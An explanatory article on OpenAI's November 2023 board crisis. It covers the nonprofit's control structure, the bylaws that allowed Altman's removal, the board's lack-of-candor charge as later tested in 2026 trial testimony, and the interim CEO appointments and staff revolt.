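# OpenAI's public statements during the November 2023 board crisis

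## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the events of November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that develops ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the company, announced on the company's blog that they had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. On November 29, OpenAI announced on the blog that Altman had returned under a mostly new board. In the twelve days between these announcements, directors, executives and staff issued memos, a letter and posts on X (formerly Twitter). To understand these statements, readers need to know that OpenAI had a corporate structure rare among technology companies. The directors of a charity could dismiss the head of a business that had raised billions of dollars, and the investors had no vote.

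### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general, says that it has no capital stock, and it therefore has no shareholders. None of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If it dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. An organization generally needs terms like these to qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts charities from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service confirmed that status for OpenAI, Inc. in November 2016.

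The certificate also sets the charity's purpose, which in 2015 was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the restated purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI calls this its mission. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do most work at least as well as people can.

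OpenAI's computing needs were growing fast, but as a charity it could accept gifts and could not sell shares. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers wanted an investment that could pay a return and would not donate billions. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit. Investors in the company received a claim on future profits but no say in its management.

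OpenAI's legal structure separated control from investment. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC. (GP stands for general partner, the partner that runs a business while others put up the money.) OpenAI GP controlled OpenAI Global LLC, the company in which outsiders invested, as well as a holding company and an investment vehicle called Aestas LLC. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled all of these companies, however the profits were split. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's own stake at only about 2% of the equity. The nonprofit itself was also small, with two employees during 2023 and $22.7 million in assets at the end of the year.

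The for-profit company was "capped-profit", meaning that each investor's return was limited and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. According to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft's limit was 100 times its initial $1 billion investment. On those figures, Microsoft would have collected $100 billion before the nonprofit received any of the excess. The cap would benefit the nonprofit only if the company became very profitable, and in 2023 OpenAI allocated no income to the nonprofit. Investors also accepted that there might never be a profit. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) has a boxed warning to investors that the duty to the mission takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

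Microsoft was the largest of these investors, putting in $10 billion in 2023 alone. Yet three days after the removal, Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI's main backers "had no power at the board level whatsoever". Microsoft did have leverage, which another article in Fortune (2023) attributed to OpenAI's dependence on it for computing. Although the bylaws gave Microsoft no way to stop the directors, they did not oblige it to make the directors' decision easy to carry out.

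### To whom the directors owed their duty

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it two main duties, according to an analysis of the crisis by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The duty of care requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests above their own. Delaware courts hold directors of nonprofits and businesses to the same standards, but the two kinds of corporation have different purposes. Directors of a business normally serve its stockholders by making the company more valuable. OpenAI, Inc. had no stockholders, and its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes", in the words of *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from Columbia Law School's blog.

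OpenAI makes a broader claim in its Charter, a public statement of its principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This is legally imprecise, since humanity cannot vote directors out or sue them. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the removal, concluded that the board was answerable only to itself. The board did not answer to investors or employees, but the article overlooks the state officials who supervise charities. *Not For Private Gain* later reminded the attorneys general of California and Delaware that each had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions.

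### The people

The board had six directors in early November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI, and the other three were independent, meaning that the company did not employ them. In the November 17 post, "OpenAI announces leadership transition", OpenAI (2023) said that the independent directors held no equity. This statement covered only the independent directors. OpenAI disclosed in its tax return that three of the thirteen directors and officers it listed for 2023 held profits interests, a form of equity pay, but did not name them.

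The ten people below appear repeatedly in the statements. Their descriptions come from the November 17 post; *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary of the leadership changes; and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reinstates Altman as CEO with changes to the governing board* (2023).

- Sam Altman, co-founder, chief executive and director.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president of the company and chairman of the board.
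- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder, chief scientist and director.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and independent director; the only one of the six directors with a seat on the three-member board announced on November 29.
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, independent director.
- Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur and independent director.
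- Mira Murati, chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive on November 17.
- Emmett Shear, co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming site Twitch, and Murati's replacement from November 19.
- Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair of the new board.
- Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary, who joined the new board.

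Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, referred to below as "the prior board", removed Altman. OpenAI later announced an "initial board" of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

### How the board could remove a director and a chief executive

Altman held two positions, and the bylaws that OpenAI, Inc. adopted in January 2016 treat them differently.

Only the corporation's "members" could remove a director, and at OpenAI the members were the directors themselves. They could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The bylaws let members act "without a meeting, without prior notice, and without a vote" if the number who signed a written consent would have been enough to carry the decision at a meeting where every member attended and voted. More than half of the directors could therefore remove a colleague by signing a document, without telling that colleague beforehand.

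The directors, acting as a board, could dismiss the chief executive or any other officer with or without cause, subject to any rights under an employment contract. The bylaws allowed the board to act in writing without a meeting only if every director consented. Otherwise it had to meet, and each director was entitled to at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided.

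Together, these rules allow a removal with no meeting and no warning. Four of the six directors can sign a consent as members to remove the other two from the board. The four are then the whole board, so their unanimous written consent is enough to dismiss the chief executive. Both Altman and Brockman had to lose their seats for this to work, because if Brockman had remained a director, the others would have needed Brockman's signature or a meeting with two days' notice. That probably helps explain why the November 17 post listed four directors rather than five, although this is an inference from the bylaws. The dates also fit, since the four signed the document that ended Altman's employment on November 16, a day before the public heard of it.

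The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, but nine sat at the start of 2023, so the members must have amended at least that clause or disregarded it. The rest of the text in force in November 2023 may also have differed. But in its return for that year, OpenAI reported no significant recent change to its governing documents and still described the directors as the members who elect the board. Other accounts also describe a majority rule. *Non-profit motives* reported that a majority of directors could add or remove board members. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, appeared as Elon Musk's expert in Musk v. Altman, the 2026 trial over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He gave a simple majority as the old threshold for firing the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

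The November 17 post is better evidence than the tax return for who was on the board that day. The return lists Altman and Brockman as directors through November 19. If that were right, four signatures on November 16 would not have been unanimous, and the dismissal would have rested on some other procedure. But the return also lists Altman as chief executive until November 19, omitting Murati's two days in that role, and Altman signed it a year after the events.

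### Counting the votes

Removing Altman required a majority of the six directors, or four votes. He and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so all four of the others had to agree.

The board had shrunk earlier in 2023, when three directors left: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, on February 6; Shivon Zilis, also a venture capitalist, on February 25; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, on May 31. The table shows the majority needed at each stage, calculated from the dates in the tax return. Its last column shows how many directors, apart from Altman and Brockman, could have declined to support Altman's removal without preventing it.

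| Period in 2023 | Directors | Majority | Directors other than Altman and Brockman | Refusals the majority could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to February 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| February 7 to February 25 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| February 26 to May 31 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| From June 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The number of votes needed to remove Altman fell from five to four in late February, once both Hoffman and Zilis had left the board. Hurd was still a director then, and his later departure did not change the threshold. It is therefore only partly true that the three departures made the removal possible.

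The departures also removed possible votes against Altman. In January, the board could have removed him even if two of the seven directors besides him and Brockman had opposed it. By November only four such directors remained, and any one of them, including Sutskever, could have blocked the removal. Whether a board of nine would have kept Altman depends on how Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have voted. If all three had backed him, the four would have fallen one vote short.

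Altman had treated the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that it was important. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but in November 2023 the board still had this power and could use it with four votes.

### The statements in order

Murati led the company for two days, followed by Shear. On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, so *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* gives that date as the end of Shear's term. The tax return gives November 29, the day Altman's reinstatement became official, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023).

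Only some of the statements were made on OpenAI's behalf. Altman's first response was a personal post on X, which DW's *Sam Altman* (2023) reported along with the board's announcement. Brockman also gave an account of the day on X. The closing message went to employees as well as the public, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*. Dates in the table are in Pacific time.

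| Date (2023) | Author | Channel | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17 | The prior board | OpenAI blog | Altman's removal; Murati as interim chief executive |
| November 17 | Altman | X | Leaving OpenAI |
| November 17 | Brockman | X | Resignation; how the removal unfolded |
| November 18 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Staff memo | Grounds for the removal |
| November 19 | The prior board | Staff memo | Defense of the removal; Shear as interim chief executive |
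| November 20 | Shear | X | Accepting the post; first plans |
| November 20 | Sutskever | X | Regret over the removal |
| November 20 | More than 700 employees | Letter to the board | Call for the directors to resign |
| November 21 | OpenAI | X | Agreement in principle on Altman's return and an initial board |
| November 21–22 | Shear | X | Welcoming the agreement |
| November 29 | Altman and Taylor | OpenAI blog; also sent to staff | Altman's reinstatement; the initial board |

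## The November 17 post and the charge of lack of candor

The prior board announced Altman's removal in seven short paragraphs, only one of which, 45 words long, explains the decision. Several of the people involved testified about the basis for that explanation at the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, so each claim in it can be checked against their testimony.

### What the directors wrote

The post is titled "OpenAI announces leadership transition" and subtitled "Sam Altman departs the company." It uses the word "transition" four times and never uses "fired", "removed" or "terminated". A reader who stopped after the first paragraph could have thought that Altman had resigned. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the day before the post, the four directors had signed a document that terminated his employment. Despite the post's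 mild wording, O'Brien (2023) wrote for the Associated Press the next morning that OpenAI had "pushed out" its chief executive.

OpenAI began by identifying the board as that of the nonprofit, the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors used the second paragraph, twice as long as the explanation of Altman's removal that follows it, to praise Murati's experience and predict a "seamless transition". They did not mention that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

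The board said it had conducted "a deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability "to exercise its responsibilities". The directors gave no example of anything Altman had misstated or held back. They did not indicate whether the problem concerned safety, money or something else, and they cited no evidence.

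"Not consistently candid" is also a weaker charge than the one Sutskever had made privately to the independent directors, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". The public wording could describe a habitual liar, but also someone who is usually open and sometimes leaves out something important. Even so, Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), a blog post from the same day, called the statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards.

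The directors then thanked Altman for his contributions, listed themselves as the board's members, and announced that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" while keeping his job. Readers could tell that Brockman had also lost his board seat only by noticing that his name was missing from the list. "Stepping down" suggests a choice, but employees wrote in a letter to the board that the directors had "removed Greg Brockman". The directors didn't explain why they demoted him, although Sutskever later testified that he had sent them a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

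The directors explained in the closing paragraph why the decision was theirs to make. They wrote that OpenAI had restructured in 2019 to raise capital while preserving the nonprofit's oversight, and that the board still had a "fundamental governance responsibility" to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. They added that a majority of the board was independent. This was true only because the removals had left three independent directors on a board of four instead of six.

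The directors did not explain how Altman's lack of candor had endangered the mission, and others soon offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often urges caution about AI. Toner rejected this kind of explanation after she left the board. In a post on X that Fortune (2023) quoted, she wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

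### Why directors depend on a candid chief executive

Directors of a nonprofit oversee its officers but do not manage it. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important responsibilities. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that it is unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Schizer was a paid expert, and his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, but his general point does not depend on those facts.

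OpenAI's independent directors had careers elsewhere and saw little of the company for themselves, so they especially depended on Altman for an accurate account of it. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and that Toner lived in Washington, D.C., at least part of the time. An OpenAI lawyer drew out these details, apparently to portray the directors as remote from the company. McCauley testified that she had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the organization's leaders to keep the board informed.

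Such directors may not find out that a report is unreliable until someone inside the company contradicts it. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Murati did so in the fall of 2023.

### How deliberative the review was

In a deposition (sworn testimony given outside court) on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. The deposition suggests that at least part of that work started later. In it, Sutskever recalled that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots after they had begun discussing Altman with him.

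Toner has said that the directors first discussed dismissing Altman in late October, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. They signed the termination document about three weeks later. During those weeks, they had serious conversations with two executives, who sent them screenshots and other documentation.

The main document was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. On the first page, he accused Altman of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

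Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked little of what he wrote. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. So did an allegation that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever also did not ask Brockman about the memo's claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" him. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

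In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had, and he recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the process that led to the removals "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience. But when the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

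The directors did deliberate, and they had documents. They also had some evidence that did not come through Sutskever, including their own dealings with Altman and conversations with Murati. The word "process" is harder to justify, because it suggests that someone tested the allegations and heard from the accused, and Sutskever's testimony describes nothing of the kind. His caution about telling Altman may have been sensible, since Altman could have tried to change the board first. But it meant that the directors, who owed a duty of care in this decision as in any other, reached their conclusion without Altman's answer to the memo.

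### Whether Altman was candid with the board

Toner gave her first long interview about the removal in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the board learned about on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in 2026. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

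In The Economist in 2024, Taylor and Summers responded to Toner's claim that nobody told the directors about the ChatGPT launch. They wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable explanation of why nobody thought the launch needed the board's attention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim.

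Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. She said Altman owned the fund and had not told the board, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, as summarized in thezvi's *OpenAI #12*. (Thezvi thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman.) Even if Altman's explanation is correct, directors cannot judge whether an interest creates a conflict unless they know about it.

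Her most serious examples concerned safety reviews. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In one case, according to Hagey's article, Altman said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

In another case, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*), Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for many hours and did not mention it. McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led to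 Altman's removal, but describes the model as GPT-4.

Hagey also reported an apparent attempt to push Toner off the board. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, which McCauley had not said. Of all the allegations, this one fits the November 17 post most closely, because it concerns a false statement to one director about another director's view of who should sit on the board. Altman did have grounds for raising the subject, since Sutskever himself testified that the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported Toner's removal. But if Hagey's account is correct, Altman had no right to invent McCauley's support.

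Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, also reported this exchange. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and the episode appears in Sutskever's memo.

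Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's statement herself. But she was also the memo's source, so the two do not independently confirm each other. Hagey reported that the company's top lawyer denied giving the advice, which supports Murati's account. But Altman allegedly made this false statement to an executive, while the directors had accused him of lacking candor with the board. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". Her evidence gave the directors a reason to doubt what Altman told them, but it does not show that he misled the board.

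Toner and McCauley both said that such incidents had accumulated. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

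Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in Sutskever's memos or in a separate set of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Anthropic. They wrote that a reader might shrug at any one incident. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the incidents together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

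The case that Altman left the directors uninformed is therefore fairly strong, and his defenders have mostly disputed how much the omissions mattered. The claim that he meant to deceive them depends more on how much weight one gives to the pattern, and on witnesses who had fallen out with him. Sutskever had a grievance. Hagey reported that he began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised control of the company's research to both him and another researcher. But when Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, neither of which gave him a reason to damage its chief executive.

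### How Altman and Taylor answered

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He called his removal "an incredible betrayal" and described a breakdown in trust and a big difference of opinion between himself and the board. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with former colleagues' statements about his honesty, Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said he had not heard McCauley's testimony.

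These answers contradict Sutskever's memo, because lying requires an intention to deceive. They are compatible with most of what the directors published, since a person can fail to be candid through haste, forgetfulness or a belief that a matter is too small to mention. Luciano-Adams wrote that the directors cited a "consistent pattern of lying" at the time. That phrase comes from the memo and does not appear in the November 17 post.

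Farrow and Marantz reported a less guarded answer from a tense call after the firing. According to people on the call, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the journalists he did not recall this. Out of context, the remark could be an admission or an expression of exasperation.

Taylor has defended Altman consistently. In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal, Taylor announced that the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two months later, he and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner's and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". At the trial, Taylor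 testified that Altman had done a great job as chief executive.

Taylor's opinion deserves weight because he had access to the review's evidence, which the public has not seen, and had worked closely with Altman. But their work together began after the events in dispute, and a chief executive who had just lost his job over a lack of candor would have a strong reason to be open with the next board. Taylor's testimonial is therefore good evidence that Altman could work honestly with a board, but much weaker evidence of how he had treated the previous one.

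### Whether the board's work suffered

The directors also claimed that Altman's conduct had hindered their work. This needs separate proof, since a board can miss a piece of news without any effect on its decisions. The launch of ChatGPT is a weak example of hindrance because Toner and McCauley have not identified a decision that the board would have made differently if Altman had told them beforehand.

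The safety reviews are a better example. Toner said in 2024 that Altman's inaccurate information made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the safety processes worked or what needed to change. If she is right that the information was inaccurate, it almost certainly hindered the board, because the directors were supposed to supervise those processes and had few other ways to learn about them. An invented opinion from McCauley could also have changed who sat on the board.

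Once directors doubt a chief executive's reports, as McCauley did, they have to check even the accurate ones, and part-time directors have little capacity for that. This would explain why a series of minor incidents could end in a loss of confidence. It also makes the claim hard for an outsider to test, because it depends on how much the directors still trusted Altman.

### Who wrote the statement, and why it gave no reasons

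The four directors were responsible for the post, but it remains unclear who wrote it. The published testimony does not show which director, lawyer or adviser chose the words "not consistently candid".

According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, the directors withheld details largely to protect Murati, because so much of their information had come from her. Specific examples could have identified her as the source, and the directors were counting on her to run the company. Toner's testimony fits this account. She said Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision.

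Protecting Murati cannot explain all of the silence. The directors themselves knew about ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund, and Toner later described both in public without exposing anyone. The nature of the complaint may also have discouraged the directors from publishing two or three examples, because readers would have judged them one at a time, and each had an innocent explanation. But the lack of examples left even OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, without an explanation. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had never received a clear reason for the firing, and suggested that "there may have been some jealousy" on the board.

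## The interim CEO announcements

The board had the legal power to appoint interim chief executives, and it appointed two in three days, first Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear, but it could not make anyone work for them. Because the directors had not explained what Altman had done wrong, each replacement would have to lead employees who did not know why he had gone.

### Murati's appointment

In the November 17 post, the directors predicted a "seamless transition" and expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati's ability to lead OpenAI. They also wrote that Brockman would stay and report to the chief executive, but he resigned that day, followed by several senior researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Microsoft learned of the leadership change one minute before the public did, and other investors found out from social media, according to Deccan Herald's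 *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times report. The directors probably believed the transition would be smooth, since WilmerHale later found that they had not expected to destabilize the company, according to OpenAI's summary of the review.

Murati became interim chief executive but did not defend the decision to remove Altman. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the removal. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing that "she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the removal herself by telling her team how much she had contributed to it.

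Toner had a point, because Murati knew much that the staff did not. But the directors had kept quiet partly to protect Murati, and Toner was now faulting her for not volunteering information they had withheld themselves. If they needed her public support, they should have secured it before naming her interim CEO.

Murati described these days differently in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said she stood by the feedback she had given the board at its request. She said she became interim chief executive when the board asked, and acted quickly once she realized that its decision was "potentially catastrophic for the company". She said OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded if she had not acted. She regretted not asking more about the transition plan, and said that in hindsight there had not been one. In her deposition,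 she had also said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial.

Criticizing Altman's management is consistent with believing that his sudden removal would wreck the company. Murati's claim that she prevented a collapse is harder to judge, because the main danger was that employees would leave, and she helped organize their threat to do so.

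### Lightcap's explanation

On Saturday, November 18, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap sent employees a memo about the removal. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed it in full. Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that executives had since spoken to the board several times to understand its reasons. He ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" as the cause and attributed the removal to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

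The directors had said nothing more in public since Friday, so Lightcap, an executive who had not taken part in their decision, was now interpreting it for them. His account was kinder to Altman. The directors had blamed Altman, writing that he was not candid with them, while Lightcap described a breakdown in communication, which could be anyone's fault. Lightcap also pledged management's full support for Murati, but in the next sentence he told employees that executives shared their concerns about how the board had handled the process.

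Lightcap's assurance about safety was too broad. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts a deposition in which McCauley confirmed six factors in the decision. One was the failure to add independent directors and an AI safety expert to the board, and three others concerned safety reviews of the GPT-4 enhancements, the test in India and GPT-4 Turbo. Lightcap may have meant that the directors objected to how Altman had reported on these reviews, not to OpenAI's safety practices. But his denial that the decision was a response to "anything related to" safety practices would lead most readers to think that safety had not come up at all.

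### The November 19 memo

By Sunday, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning. In one, she confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. She could offer Altman a job, but only the board could make him chief executive again, and it refused. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not have the position, and that they wanted a new chief executive that night. They had chosen Shear rather than her, and she described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy."

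That night, the directors defended their decision in a memo to staff, which D'Angelo, Toner, Sutskever and McCauley signed. They called Altman's removal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They wrote that his "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that any chief executive must be "honest and transparent" with the board.

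The memo's charge of "lack of transparency" was sharper than the one on the blog because it dropped the qualifier "consistently". The directors also corrected Lightcap's account by blaming Altman again. But they still cited no incidents, so employees who had doubted the first explanation had little reason to accept the second. Murati had texted Microsoft's Satya Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field takes to mean the memo.

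The directors named Shear as interim chief executive in the same memo, praising his "unique mix of skills, expertise and relationships". Two days earlier, they had called Murati "uniquely qualified" for the job.

### Shear's statement and the missing blog post

Shear introduced himself on X at about 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, November 20. Shear (2023) wrote that the board had called him that day and that he had accepted the job after a few hours' thought. He said that the board had handled the process and communications around Altman's removal "very badly". He promised that within 30 days he would hire an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment, collect the views of employees, partners, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team. Depending on what he learned, he would push for changes, including "significant governance changes if necessary".

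In a postscript, Shear wrote that "the board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He did not reveal that reasoning, although several people asked in the replies. His wording was more careful than Lightcap's, because directors can distrust a chief executive's reports about safety reviews without having a specific disagreement with him about safety. Shear also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. He probably meant this to reassure staff and Microsoft, since he had publicly favored slowing advanced AI development.

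OpenAI apparently never announced Shear's appointment on its blog. Axios learned of it from an unnamed source and credited The Information with reporting that Sutskever had told staff on Sunday night. The New York Times saw an internal memo, and Shear posted about the appointment himself. None of these accounts cites a blog post, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Axios or The New York Times. OpenAI listed Shear in its tax return for 2023.

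The board published its vaguest explanation under its own name and gave its stronger one only to employees, in a memo that the public knew through the sentences journalists quoted. Someone who read only OpenAI's blog would have learned of Murati's appointment on November 17 and Altman's return on November 29, but not that Shear had led the company or that the directors had defended their decision a second time.

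### The employee letter

Employees responded on Monday with a letter to the board, threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that the directors' conduct had made it "obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

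News reports gave different numbers of signatures because the list grew all day:

- The journalist Kara Swisher first counted 505 of 700 employees, as quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).
- McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, recorded more than 650 at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 at 6:58 p.m.
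- The count had reached 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report.
- Field, writing in 2026, put the total at more than 750.

Swisher's figure of 700 employees was too low, since most outlets gave about 770. Based on the Financial Times' figures, 97% of the staff had signed by Monday night.

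Not all the employees who signed the letter did so out of loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the board should resign but did not sign. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he objected that the letter did not call for an independent new board and said there was pressure to sign. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many employees wanted Altman to return than of how many thought he had been honest.

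The employees also complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported. The complaint was fair coming from most of the staff, but Murati, the first to sign the letter, had supplied much of the evidence herself, and the directors had just explained their reasons to her in person.

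### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft made it credible that employees would carry out their threat to quit, which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. On Sunday it promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new research unit. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's current technology, according to *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023), so employees who moved could expect to continue much of the same work.

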